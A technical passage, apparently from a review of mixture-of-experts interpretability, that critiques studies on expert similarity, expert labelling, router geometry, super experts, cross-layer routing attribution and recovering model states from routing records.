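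The similarity figure can't support this conclusion, because both states contain the same residual stream. Suppose the residual stream has length 10 and two updates each have length 1, unrelated to the stream and to each other. Adding each update separately to the stream gives two states of length √101 with a dot product of 100, so their similarity is 100/101, or 0.99. Even if the two updates point in opposite directions, the similarity is 99/101, or 0.98. Two unrelated updates would produce a similarity of 0.95 if the residual stream were about 4.4 times as long as each update. The updates in the experiment were also related to each other, since the top expert is one of the six.

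Comparing the updates without the residual stream would avoid the problem. The paper lists individual experts' outputs among the things it projects onto words, but it reports no similarity for them.

The perplexity result is better evidence because it concerns what the model predicts. A 5% rise corresponds to an increase in loss of only 0.05. But interpreting that rise requires a baseline, the perplexity with all six routed experts removed, which the paper's results don't include. If removing all six raised perplexity by 6%, the top expert would account for almost none of their contribution, whereas if removing them doubled perplexity, it would account for almost all of it. The first case is plausible because the model also has two shared experts. In the smaller DeepSeekMoE model described earlier, replacing the shared expert with one more routed expert raised perplexity by about 80%, so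 in this family of models the routed experts seem to add to a prediction that other parts have already largely formed.

Other evidence goes against the claim that one expert is enough. In *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, Tian, Xu and Li (2026) kept each token's expert set fixed and added the selected experts in order of router score. They tested three layers each of OLMoE (an open model that selects 8 of 64 experts per layer), Mixtral and DeepSeekMoE 16B. Adding a second or later expert improved next-token prediction in 24 of 39 cases, and the other 15 estimates were inconclusive. In a small training experiment, a model using two experts per token also beat a model using one, with all three random seeds.

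Tian and colleagues also measured how redundant the experts look. For each expert, they found the 128 directions that best describe the tokens the router sends to it and calculated how much of a new token's state those directions cover. The directions of higher-ranked experts usually covered much of what a lower-ranked expert's directions could, but the lower-ranked expert often still improved the prediction, so two experts can receive similar inputs and process them differently.

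Liu (2026), in *Geometric Asymmetry in MoE Specialization*, found a similar pattern by comparing the experts' derivatives. Liu averaged the matrix of derivatives of each expert's output with respect to its input, then computed the cosine similarity between the averaged matrices for every pair of experts in a layer. The mean similarity was between 0.03 and 0.09 in Mixtral and almost exactly zero in Qwen1.5-MoE, while the experts' inputs lay along largely separate, partly overlapping sets of directions. Near-zero similarity shows that the experts are not copies of one another, but it reveals little about how different their jobs are, because two unrelated large matrices normally have a similarity near zero.

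### Naming experts by their strongest outputs

Herbst and colleagues argue that it is possible to say what each expert does, and they start from the neurons inside the experts. A neuron here is one number in a feed-forward block's inner layer. In dense models, a typical neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. To test whether neurons in experts are less polysemantic, the researchers trained classifiers for 12 models to detect 58 concepts (parts of speech, elements of LaTeX and code, and kinds of text) from only a few neurons at a time. They scored the classifiers with F1, which combines precision (the share of positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases found) and equals 1 when both are perfect.

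The classifiers on MoE models often did almost as well with a single neuron as with many, and far better than single-neuron classifiers on dense models with the same number of active parameters. OLMoE, with about 1 billion active parameters, also beat a dense model from the same family with 7 billion. Mixtral runs a quarter of its experts on each token, and its neurons were less clean than those of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs a sixteenth.

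Two features of the test favour MoE models. First, Herbst and colleagues report the best result over all layers and, for MoE models, over all experts as well. OLMoE has 1,024 experts, while a dense model has only one block per layer, so the MoE model has more chances of a high score. Second, they trained and tested each classifier only on tokens that the router had sent to that expert. They did this to measure what the expert itself represents, but it can leave a lopsided sample. If 90% of the tokens sent to an expert show the concept, a classifier that always answers yes has an F1 of 0.95. Sparser routing may well go with cleaner neurons, as they found, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

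They then labelled whole experts. For each expert they collected the 20 text snippets in which its vector `g_i · E_i(x)` was longest at some token, and added the three words that the vector promoted most at those tokens. They ranked snippets by the vector's length because an expert with a high gate weight can still output almost nothing. A language model then wrote a one-sentence description of the expert, and a second run of the model judged whether new snippets fitted the description.

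They labelled every expert in 14 layers across three models. Most descriptions scored above 0.8. Many of them name narrow operations:

| Expert | Responds to | Raises |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, layer 1, expert 57 | chemical word endings such as "amine" | word pieces that continue technical terms |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, layer 15, expert 0 | "and" and similar words | likely completions, such as "like" after "boots and the" |
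| OLMoE, layer 15, expert 17 | formatting commands in LaTeX | closing brackets |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, layer 44, expert 12 | Iranian provinces, counties and districts | place names and census phrases |

Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialize in fine-grained tasks instead of broad subjects such as biology. As a second line of evidence, they grouped the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters of similar words and measured how much the words each expert promoted differed from the average for its layer. In OLMoE's late layers, the difference was much larger with 5,000 clusters than with 10. Part of this gap comes from the way the score is calculated. Merging clusters can only hide differences between two distributions, so using fewer clusters tends to lower the score whatever the experts do.

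They also tested 30 of the OLMoE labels on new sentences. A language model used each label to write 20 sentences, each with a trigger word, on which the expert should run, and a target word, which the expert should make more likely. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room". In most cases, the expert ranked first or at least in the top eight of the layer's 64 experts by direct contribution to the target. On sentences written for other experts, the router did not select it at all in 80% of cases.

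The control result is good evidence that the labels predict routing, but the top-eight result adds little. OLMoE selects eight experts per token and the other 56 contribute zero, so any selected expert that promotes the target word at all is in the top eight. The test only divides up the output of an ordinary run without removing anything, so it can't replace the patching experiments on single experts, although Herbst and colleagues call it causal attribution.

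### One role or many?

*RouterInterp*, presented at ICML 2026, reaches a different conclusion about the same kind of expert. It first argues that text contains far more distinct topics, constructions and patterns than a layer has experts, so each expert must handle many. These could be related, in which case a phrase such as "medical text" would describe the expert, or they could be unrelated.

An expert is likely to handle an assortment of topics, for two reasons. First, topics that never occur at the same token can share an expert's neurons without interfering, whereas closely related topics would interfere with each other. Second, the training penalty for uneven use pushes the router to spread each batch of text over all the experts. If a batch covers only a few subjects, the router can avoid the penalty only by splitting each subject among many experts.

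To test this, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde used sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite a model's state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features have a recognizable meaning. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted its selection, had a language model describe each one, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert with one coherent subject should have all its features in one group. On average, an expert's features fell into 11.3 groups in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE. One expert responded both to preprocessor commands in C and to herbs and spices, and another to medical conditions and electronic components.

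An expert's features covered 11 of the 50 groups, compared with about 16.6 under random assignment, so they are more alike than chance would predict but far from sharing a single theme. The test is somewhat unfair to the view that each expert handles one subject, since a subject as broad as "medical text" might reasonably spread over several groups. Still, it is difficult to see how one subject could cover 11.

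This does not contradict the finding about neurons. An expert could have one neuron that responds only to LaTeX brackets and another that responds only to spices, and still have a mixed role. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025), a study of very small artificial models that both groups cite, concerns what experts represent internally. *RouterInterp* points out that a router can give an expert a mixed set of jobs even if the expert represents them separately. The disagreement is over whether the finding about neurons extends to whole experts. Herbst and colleagues assume that the router sends each expert a coherent family of inputs, but the feature counts suggest that it does not.

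The two groups' scores for their labels look very far apart, but they come from different tests:

| | Herbst and colleagues | *RouterInterp* |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for the label | snippets with the expert's largest outputs, plus the words it raises | snippets grouped by 45 predictive features, with selected and unselected tokens |
| Positive test examples | 10, from the expert's strongest moments | 15, from any text with a token sent to the expert |
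| Negative test examples | 10 | 85 |
| F1 for always answering yes | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| F1 of the labels | above 0.8 for most experts | 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b, 0.60 on OLMoE |

Lasy and colleagues also tested the other group's labelling method. It scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE, where a simple table of each expert's 100 most frequent tokens scored 0.34. For 19% of OLMoE's experts, the labels were so narrow that they scored zero. Lasy and colleagues have a competing method, and they used different language models to write and judge the labels, so the other group's method might do somewhat better when that group runs it. But the poor result has a plausible explanation. The 20 snippets with the largest outputs show only an expert's most extreme behaviour, and if the expert has a dozen unrelated jobs, the snippets may all come from one of them.

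The two methods therefore disagree about how much of an expert a label describes. "Closes LaTeX brackets" may accurately describe when an expert's output is largest but poorly describe the other tokens it processes. Reports of experts that specialize in a language have the same limitation. An expert that runs often on Spanish text helps process Spanish, but it may still do mostly other things.

Descriptions built from features are better but far from complete. In gpt-oss-20b their recall was 0.64 and their precision 0.47, so more than half of the snippets that matched a description had no token sent to the expert. The method also depends on the quality of the autoencoder. In layer 16 of gpt-oss-20b, where the autoencoder reproduced the state least accurately, the features predicted routing worse than the model's own neurons did.

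### Experts and the geometry of states

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, doubt that human categories are the right place to look for an expert's role. Their starting point is that the router is linear. If `W` is the matrix whose rows are the router directions `w_i`, the scores for two tokens with states `h_1` and `h_2` differ by `W · (h_1 − h_2)`. The distance between the two sets of scores is therefore at most a constant times the distance between the states. A general bound of this kind is loose, so they derive a tighter one that uses only the directions along which real states vary most:

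`‖W·h_1 − W·h_2‖ ≤ ‖W·Π‖ · ‖Π·(h_1 − h_2)‖ + small remainder`

`Π` keeps the part of a vector that lies along those main directions. Two tokens with similar states get similar scores, so they mostly go to the same experts, except where two experts are nearly tied. On this account, experts seem to specialize because the model gives similar states to similar inputs, and the router only preserves that similarity.

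The authors checked the bound on pairs of tokens in five models, and it held. They call similarity of states "both necessary and sufficient" for similarity in expert use, but their measurements support only sufficiency, because tokens with very different states sometimes had similar scores. This would be expected if each expert handles several unrelated kinds of input.

They then looked at cases in which expert use should follow meaning and found that it often didn't. They took solutions by 60 language models to 30 competition mathematics questions and compared which experts handled most of the tokens in each. Solutions to the same question by two different models shared about 60% of their most-used experts, no more than solutions to different questions by the same model. The writing model's style seems to have affected expert use as much as the mathematics did.

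In its late layers, gpt-oss-20b used almost the same experts to read a difficult general-knowledge exam question as to read an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick used a single handwritten paragraph to pick the 12 busiest of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, and removed the rest. The model's loss on prompts about four different topics rose by less than 10%. It rose substantially when the text included the model's own answers, so the removed experts were needed for generating text but hardly needed for reading it. They suspect that the effect comes from gpt-oss's fixed format for starting an answer, since ERNIE-4.5, which does not reason at length before answering, did not show it.

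This is also a problem for labels, because both labelling methods above collect their examples from existing text that the model reads, and the experts in a model like gpt-oss may do different things when it writes. Routing also depends on context. In the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, the word "apple" went to much the same experts in an everyday sentence as in a passage about programming, but the overlap shrank in later layers, so a label that lists words will fit experts in early layers better than those in late ones.

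This work shows that an expert's role depends on the state, and that subjects such as "mathematics" are a poor guide to the state. It does not show that experts have no describable role. The features in *RouterInterp* are directions in the state, so a description built from them is one way of doing what Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick say is necessary. The main difference is that they are less optimistic, because they think understanding experts is at least as hard as understanding a model's internal states in general, which is an unsolved problem in dense models too.

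### Experts that run on every token

All of these methods need some tokens on which an expert ran and others on which it did not. A shared expert runs on every token, so its routing frequency is 100% for Spanish, mathematics and LaTeX alike, and no unselected tokens can serve as negative examples. Chaudhari and colleagues largely set shared experts aside because they assumed, based on the design of DeepSeekMoE, that these experts hold common knowledge.

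In a model with several shared experts, such as DeepSeekMoE 16B, it doesn't make sense to ask what each one does separately. DeepSeekMoE 16B's two shared experts receive the same input and add their output at full weight, so together they equal a single feed-forward block with twice as many neurons. A researcher could move a neuron from one to the other without changing the model's outputs. This is not true of routed experts, because a neuron's contribution depends on its expert's gate weight.

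Projecting a shared expert's output onto words still works, but part of that output may be nearly the same for every token, and the words whose scores it raises will appear in every list. Subtracting the expert's average output over many tokens before projecting would show what the expert does for a particular token. The same method works for feed-forward blocks in dense models.

Removing shared experts shows that they matter, but not what they do. *FastMMoE* (2025), a study of speeding up models that process images, halved the number of routed experts for image tokens in DeepSeek-VL2, from six to three. The average benchmark score barely changed (72.83 against 72.77). Reducing the shared experts as well lowered scores sharply, especially for reading text within images. The paper attributes this decline to losing general knowledge that applies to both text and images. That is possible, but,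 as in the DeepSeekMoE experiment, some of the decline may come simply from removing a large term. The R-lens's fourfold weight on shared experts, which its developers chose because it gave better readings, doesn't reveal those experts' content either.

According to *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), a shared expert helps when one rule for all inputs can learn the common part of the problem better than the routed experts could, and that part need not be simple. The theory therefore doesn't imply that what shared experts hold is simple just because it is common.

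### Routed experts that act like shared ones

Some routed experts seem to play a similar role without being designed to. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, looked for them in OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They sorted the exam questions of the MMLU benchmark into nine subjects and calculated each expert's average gate weight for every subject. In each layer, a "standing committee" of two to five experts ranked near the top in almost all subjects. These experts took 30% to 70% of the total weight in the layers the paper lists. The highest figure came from DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which already has two shared experts.

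By default, however, they measured the weights only at the last token of each question. If the questions all end the same way, such as with "Answer:", the last tokens will have similar states whatever the subject, and by the argument from geometry they will go to the same experts. A supplementary analysis used ordinary web text, but the main result may have more to do with how exam questions end than with knowledge stored in the experts. The evidence for the committee's supposed function is also thin. Wang, Xu and colleagues infer that the committee controls reasoning and grammar because words such as "which", "suppose" and "the" went to its members in several subjects. But these words are common in every subject, so they would go to the same experts even if those experts controlled neither.

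They also switched off committees in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, one layer at a time. Accuracy fell from 0.39 to 0.12 for an early layer, 0.09 for a middle one and 0.03 for a late one, and the model gave no answer in over a third of cases. They acknowledge that they did not systematically compare this with removing other experts. The procedure also rescales the remaining gate weights. If a committee holds 61% of the weight, as one in a middle layer did, each remaining expert's output grows to about 2.5 times its usual size, which could hurt performance on its own.

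The evidence is much stronger for the "super experts" that Su, Li and colleagues describe in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025). The name refers to the size of their outputs, not how often they run. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, one expert in each of three early layers produced the largest output values, 744, 540 and 430, and the next largest was 63.5. Mixtral has one such expert among 256, and DeepSeek-R1 has 10 among 15,677. The same experts stood out in every kind of text tested, and remained so after the base model was trained further into a chat model.

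Su and colleagues removed these experts and, as a control, the same number of randomly chosen ones, in some trials from the same layers:

| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Intact | Without its 3 super experts | Without 3 random experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine benchmarks | 70.2 | 55.0 | 70.4 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 89.6 | 42.4 | 89.8 |
| Competition mathematics (Math-500), with reasoning | 88.0 | 1.4 | 89.0 |
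| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 8.7 | 59.9 | 8.7 |

Removing 3 of the model's 6,144 experts made it repeat itself until it ran out of space when reasoning through mathematics problems. Removing three other experts had almost no effect.

Su and colleagues traced the damage to the first token of the text. Whatever that token is, the routers give these experts very high scores on it, and the experts add enormous values to its state that persist through nearly all later layers. Many attention heads in later layers direct most of their attention to this token, a pattern known as an attention sink. Removing the super experts eliminated the sink, reducing attention to the first token by about 90% or more through most of the model.

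The super experts' role can be named. They make the first token's state very large, which Su and colleagues found by following the values through the network and removing their source. Projecting the experts' vectors onto words would miss this. The vectors are at the first position, so on this path they have exactly zero direct effect on the word predicted at the end of a long prompt, and all of their influence passes through attention in later layers. Labelling the experts by their largest outputs would probably fail as well, because the 20 strongest examples would all peak at the first token of their snippets, and a language model would have to find a common theme among 20 unrelated openings.

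## What decides which experts a token is sent to?

The router chooses experts for a token using the scores `s_i = w_i · x`, where `x` is the token's normalized state and `w_i` is expert `i`'s router direction. An expert's role is hard to name partly because it depends on which tokens the router sends there.

The dot product of `x` with `w_i` depends only on the part of `x` that lies along `w_i`. Together, the `N` scores depend only on the part of `x` in the span of the router directions (all sums of multiples of those directions), which has at most `N` dimensions. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 256 routed experts per layer and a state with 2,048 entries, so at least 1,792 dimensions of the state have no effect on how a layer ranks its experts.

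Suppose a state has three entries and two experts have router directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The state (2, 1, 5) gives scores of 2 and 1. Changing the 5 to −50 changes neither score. Adding (3, 3, 0) raises both scores by 3, which changes neither the ranking nor the softmax weights, because both depend only on differences between scores. So even within the span of the router directions, one dimension can have no effect on routing.

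Most models have an even smaller span relative to the state. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, studied six models, including these four:

| Model | Experts per MoE layer | Entries in the state | Largest possible span, as a share of dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 2,880 | 1.1% |
| OLMoE | 64 | 2,048 | 3.1% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 128 | 4,096 | 3.1% |
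| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 2,048 | 6.3% |

A steering vector chosen without regard to the router will usually change the router's scores somewhat, even though the span is small. On average, a random direction in Qwen3.6's state has an eighth of its squared length, or about 35% of its length, inside a 256-dimensional span.

### Normalization, biases and later layers

The guarantee that changes outside the span leave the ranking alone needs care, because researchers usually edit the residual stream `h`, while the router uses its normalized copy `x`. Normalization usually divides `h` by its size and multiplies each entry by a learned number. An edit outside the span can still change the size of `h`, which rescales every score by the same factor. If the size doubles, scores of 2 and 1 become 1 and 0.5. The ranking stays the same, but the gate weights move from 0.73 and 0.27 to 0.62 and 0.38.

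Some models also add a fixed bias to each expert's score when selecting experts. In *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026) describe the training rule behind these biases, a version of which DeepSeek-V3 uses. After each step, the bias rises a little for experts that received too few tokens and falls for those that received too many. In the models they trained, the bias affects which experts run but not their gate weights, so an expert can be selected ahead of one with a higher score.

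With biases, rescaling can change the ranking. Suppose two experts have scores of 2 and 1 and biases of 0 and 0.8. The first ranks higher, with a total of 2 against 1.8. If an edit outside the span doubles the size of `h`, the scores halve but the biases don't change, so the second expert ranks higher, with 1.3 against 1. In a model with biases, the guarantee is therefore exact for edits to `x` but not for edits to `h`.

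The guarantee also does not extend to later layers. The selected experts take all of `x` as input, attention can copy any part of the state to other positions, and the next router has its own directions. *RARE* (2026), a steering method for MoE models, removes the part of each edit that lies in the router's span, but it still needs a separate correction at some later layers because the routing drifts there.

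### Control and content

Ye and colleagues use this geometry to split the state in two at every layer. They apply singular value decomposition to the matrix `W` whose rows are the router directions:

`W = U · Σ · Vᵀ`

The columns of `V` with nonzero singular values are perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space as the router directions. Projecting the state onto them gives the two parts:

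`control = V · Vᵀ · x`

`content = x − control`

In the three-entry example, the control signal is (2, 1, 0) and the content is (0, 0, 5). The split has no parameters to train or settings to choose. The experts receive both parts.

The researchers ran about two million tokens of web text through the six models. They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the top-scoring expert from each part of the state:

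| Part of the state | Accuracy for the current layer's top expert | Accuracy for the next layer's top expert |
|---|---|---|
| Control | about 99% | about 35% |
| Content | about 67% | about 65–75% |

The 99% is expected, because the control signal determines the scores. The content cannot influence selection at its own layer, but it still predicts the selected expert 67% of the time because the parts of a state are correlated. So being able to predict routing from a quantity is not evidence that the quantity affects routing.

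Ye and colleagues conclude that the control signal contains almost no information about the next layer's choice, and that experts turn one layer's content into the next layer's control signal. The first claim is too strong, because 35% accuracy is far above chance when there are 32 to 128 experts. The comparison also favours the content, which has many more dimensions for a probe to use. The content parts of neighbouring layers had a cosine similarity of about 0.75 to 0.90 and the control parts a much lower one, which they describe as a control signal that rotates. But neighbouring routers have different directions, so the control part would differ between layers even if the state did not change. It is safer to conclude that successive routers use different low-dimensional parts of the state.

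In all six models, probes predicted a token's language, identity and position much better from the content than from the control signal, especially in the middle layers. These features do enter the control signal in the earliest and last layers. The gap between the content and the control signal would explain why studies that looked for experts specialized in a language or a word often found only weak patterns.

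If the middle routers respond less to a word's form, they may respond more to its meaning. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*. They took pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "carry" in a sentence about camping gear and in one about sound carrying over water, and counted how many experts the two uses had in common. In six models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Mixtral, the overlap was higher when the word kept its meaning, mostly in the middle layers. Sentences that use a word in the same sense also tend to resemble each other in other ways, so they ran a second test that changed only one word in a sentence. Replacing "glorious" with "splendid" preserved more of the routing than replacing it with "notable". The differences were statistically clear but small.

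Expert selections across all layers can reveal most of a text, even when word identity makes up a low share of one layer's control signal. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) trained a decoder to reconstruct text from only the identities of the experts that gpt-oss-20b selected in all 24 layers. It recovered 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages. Some of this accuracy comes from the surrounding text, since a decoder that treated each token separately recovered 63.1%. One layer can select at most 35,960 different sets of four experts, fewer than the 201,088 tokens in the vocabulary, but 24 layers together allow far more combinations. The decoder's input also included the early layers, where word identity still affects routing. Nuriyev and Kulp did not test a decoder on the middle layers alone, which would test the claim about content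 more directly.

### Why a path may be easier to name

If each router uses a different part of the state, a token's route through several layers should indicate its topic more precisely than any single router's choice. According to *RouterInterp*, each expert handles several narrow, unrelated topics. Suppose one expert responds to medical conditions and electronic components, and an expert in the next layer responds to medical conditions and herbs and spices. A token that goes through both is probably about medicine, even though neither expert handles only that topic.

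Ye and colleagues define an expert path as the list of top-scoring experts over a run of consecutive layers. They collected the paths of about 10 million English, Chinese and Spanish tokens through layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b and grouped tokens with identical paths. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words for the same idea, another contained "cholesterol", "sugar" and the Spanish "grasa" (fat), and a third contained brand names such as Adidas and McDonald. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a colon took visibly different paths in a Python type annotation, before a list, and between the hours and minutes of a clock time.

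Some of this neatness comes from counting. With 32 experts and nine layers, there are about 35 trillion possible paths, so any group of tokens that share one is likely to be narrow, and narrow groups are easy to name. Ye and colleagues ran a comparison that addresses this. They sorted tokens into 32 clusters per layer, using the control signal, the content or the whole state, and then grouped tokens that fell into the same clusters in all nine layers. At least 95% of the groups were interpretable whichever part they used, so being easy to name does not set the control signal apart. The difference was in what the groups had in common:

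| Clusters built from | Different tokens per sample of 10 |
|---|---|
| Control | 4.3 |
| Whole state | 1.4 |
| Content | 1.1 |

Content groups mostly repeated one token, whereas control groups contained different words with a similar function. This supports the claim that routing follows function more than form in these layers. There would be a great many paths to name, however, so it is unclear how much of the model's behaviour a catalogue of them could describe. The definition of a path also includes only the top expert at each layer, although gpt-oss-20b runs four.

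A path's name describes the tokens that take it, but not what the experts on the path do to them. Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, have since changed the model's output by forcing tokens onto chosen paths, but they leave open whether paths have the same role when the model chooses them itself.

### Tracing a decision back through the model

The control signal at layer 10 must come from somewhere earlier. Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can find out where by splitting a router score in the same way as a logit. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*, hold the normalization at its value in the actual run and write the score of expert `n` as

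`s_n = w_n · norm*(embedding) + Σ w_n · norm*(a_l) + Σ w_n · norm*(f_l)`

where `a_l` and `f_l` are the attention and MoE outputs of layer `l`. The sums run over everything that entered the stream before the router. They can split `a_l` further into attention heads, and `f_l` into individual experts.

A positive term raises the expert's score and a negative one lowers it. A component that adds 0.5 to every expert's score does not affect the routing, so Li and colleagues measure a component's influence by the variance of its contributions across all the experts in the layer, rather than by their size alone. A component that adds 1 to one expert's score and subtracts 1 from another's has a high variance and may change which of them runs.

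They applied this to short passages of web text in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral, and reported the first token of each passage separately because it behaves differently. A token's own embedding strongly affects routing in the first layers, but its influence fades quickly. After those layers, the outputs of earlier MoE layers usually matter more than the outputs of attention. This agrees with the idea that experts prepare the input for later routing decisions.

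A few experts account for much of the influence on routing in later layers. In OLMoE, expert 9 in layer 1 and expert 14 in layer 4 stand out (counting layers from 0). Their influence peaks around layer 6 and again near layer 10, rather than fading steadily with distance. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, expert 92 in layer 2 has the most influence on almost all later layers, while expert 68 in layer 1 strongly affects the next layer but has little effect after that. Both Qwen experts are among the super experts that Su and colleagues identified by their enormous outputs. But a large output does not guarantee influence on routing. One of DeepSeek-V2-Lite's super experts ranks only 55th in influence among the 64 experts in its layer.

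These figures describe direct contributions, so they have the same limits as the direct effect of an expert on a logit. In a small causal check on OLMoE, Li and colleagues removed the contribution of each expert in layer 1 from the router scores in layers 5, 10 and 15 and measured how far the originally selected experts moved in the ranking. Removing expert 9's contribution moved them far more than removing any other expert's. Across all 64 experts, the rank correlation between variance and movement was 0.58 to 0.71, so variance is a reasonable but imperfect guide to influence.

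When the researchers set the output of expert 9 to zero, layers 1 and 4 no longer influenced later routing. Zeroing expert 14 left only a faint trace of layer 1's influence. The researchers infer that expert 9 causes expert 14 to be selected and that both are needed for the effect on later routing.

Li and colleagues also replaced the lowest-ranked selected expert with one that had not been selected. The pattern of influence hardly changed, even when the replacement was the expert ranked last. They suggest that the selected experts are partly redundant. But the test compares averages over many tokens, so individual tokens could have gone to different experts in later layers without changing the pattern.

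### How routers and experts come to match

Training ties each router direction to its expert's input weights. If a row of weights `r` affects the output only through the dot product `r · x`, its derivative is some number times `x`. This is true of both the router directions and the rows of an expert's input matrices. When a token with state `x` goes to expert `i`, training therefore moves the router direction `w_i` and those rows along the line of `x`, by different amounts. Ahrac and colleagues call this geometric coupling. Over many tokens, both sets of weights become weighted sums of the states that the router sent to that expert.

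Their derivation assumes that an expert that did not run gets no update from the token. This is true when the softmax covers only the selected scores. In models that take the softmax over all `N` scores, the denominator includes the unselected scores too. Every token therefore makes a small update to every router direction, and the coupling should be looser.

The penalty for uneven use also loosens it. To test this, they trained two models with 1 billion parameters from the same starting point, one with the penalty and one with biases instead. The average cosine similarity between router directions was 0.57 to 0.63 with the penalty and 0.13 to 0.32 without it. Wang and colleagues, who explain expert use by the similarity of states, derive a related effect. If all tokens' states share a component that favours certain experts, those experts get too many tokens, so the penalty pushes the router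 to give every expert the same score for that component. The two results are compatible, because anything that all router directions have in common adds a similar amount to each expert's score and has little effect on the ranking.

Fully trained models also show signs of coupling. In OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a higher router score was associated with stronger input to the selected expert's neurons. Ahrac and colleagues then removed the component along the router direction from the input to each selected expert in OLMoE, while keeping the expert set and gate weights fixed. In 15 of 16 layers, this raised the loss 1.6 to 54 times as much as the median increase for 32 control directions taken from the expert's own weights.

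The experts also use the control signal, which complicates the names "control" and "content". Editing the control signal therefore changes both which experts run and what they compute, although Ye and colleagues suggest that it might change which experts run without damaging what they work on.

Ahrac and colleagues trained a model whose router has no learned weights. It keeps a running average of the states sent to each expert and sends each new token to the experts whose averages are most similar to its own state, with small biases to balance the load. Its training perplexity was 15.40, compared with 15.01 for a learned router with the same kind of biases. The gap was largest for rare words and for tokens near the boundary between experts. So similarity to earlier tokens explains much of what a learned router does, at least at this small scale.

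### Reading a model's state from its routing

If routing depends on the state, records of routing should contain information about the state. In *Beyond the Trace*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to recover a readable description of a model's reasoning from these records alone. They first built a target description using the Jacobian lens, which gives each word in the vocabulary a direction in the state.

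The researchers sampled 400 states from a model's own solutions to competition mathematics problems and picked out the word directions most prominent in them. They merged near-duplicates into families, kept 64 families and averaged each one into a single axis. A state's J64 is its set of readings on these axes. The researchers later gave the axes names such as caution, arithmetic, constraint and optionality. On gpt-oss-20b, 26 of the 64 axes mark a type of text, such as digits or non-English script, instead of a concept.

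The axis names may be inaccurate. At 99.6% of the positions where an axis had a high reading, no word from its family occurred within eight tokens. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that J64 captures states the model does not put into words, but a wrongly named axis would give the same result. The names do have some support, because when a family word did appear, its own axis rose by 1.3 standard deviations on average and the other axes hardly moved. For 19 axes, the family words were too rare for this check.

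Chen and colleagues then predicted J64 from routing. For each of three layers, they averaged each expert's gate weight over all the tokens in a solution. They also included one number per layer measuring how evenly the gate weights were spread, for a total of 99 numbers for gpt-oss-20b. They used a ridge regression (a linear fit that penalizes large coefficients) to estimate the 64 readings from these numbers. The estimates are called R64. They fitted the regression on some questions and tested it on others.

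Across eight settings of gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the median correlation between an axis's estimate and its true reading was 0.69 to 0.86. It was 0.42 to 0.48 when the estimate used the routing of a single token, and near zero when the researchers shuffled the routing records among solutions. On gpt-oss-20b, R64 kept 95 to 100% of J64's advantage over word counts in predicting whether a solution would be correct.

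This correlation could come from the question. Geometry problems might produce both geometry-related readings and a characteristic use of experts, even if the routing reflected nothing about the particular solution. Chen and colleagues therefore removed from each solution's J64 readings whatever its words and length could predict. Routing still explained 8.2% of the remaining variance at gpt-oss-20b's low reasoning setting and 8.5% at the medium one. When they swapped the routing records between different answers to the same question, these figures fell to 1.5% and 1.1%, so most of the remaining link is specific to the individual solution. Much of the original correlation also overlaps with what the text already reveals, since routing explained only about 8% of the variance that the text's words and length could not predict.

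None of this shows that routing causes the state that J64 describes. The router computes its scores from the state, so the records are a compressed copy of some of the state's contents, and a regression can recover those contents whether or not the choice of experts matters. If all the experts in layer 20 were replaced with copies of a single expert, in a model whose gate weights sum to 1, the choice of experts there would make no difference to anything the model does afterwards. The router would still send different states to different copies, and a regression could still recover much the same information about the state from its records. Routing in an earlier layer could in principle help to cause a later state, but the correlation would look the same if both reflected what the model was working on.

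Chen and colleagues' results illustrate the difference. They looked for experts whose outputs push the state along a given axis, since these are the natural candidates for a cause, and edited router scores to test some of them. One axis, which they call "hover", tracks a solution that circles a problem without solving it. The expert whose output consistently pushed along this axis ranked only 80th of 96 by its weight in the regression. None of the five experts with the largest weights was among those they chose to edit. The regression gives larger weights to experts that run often and vary a lot between solutions, because those are the best predictors.

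## How does routing change the effect of an intervention?

To find out what the choice of experts causes, a researcher has to edit something and run the rest of the model, because records of routing aren't enough. The edit changes the inputs to later layers and may also change which experts run there.

A researcher can separate the two by running the edited model twice. In one run the later routers choose again (natural routing). In the other, every later layer keeps the expert set it used before the edit (fixed routing). For any output measure, such as a logit difference,

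`effect under natural routing = effect under fixed routing + rerouting effect`

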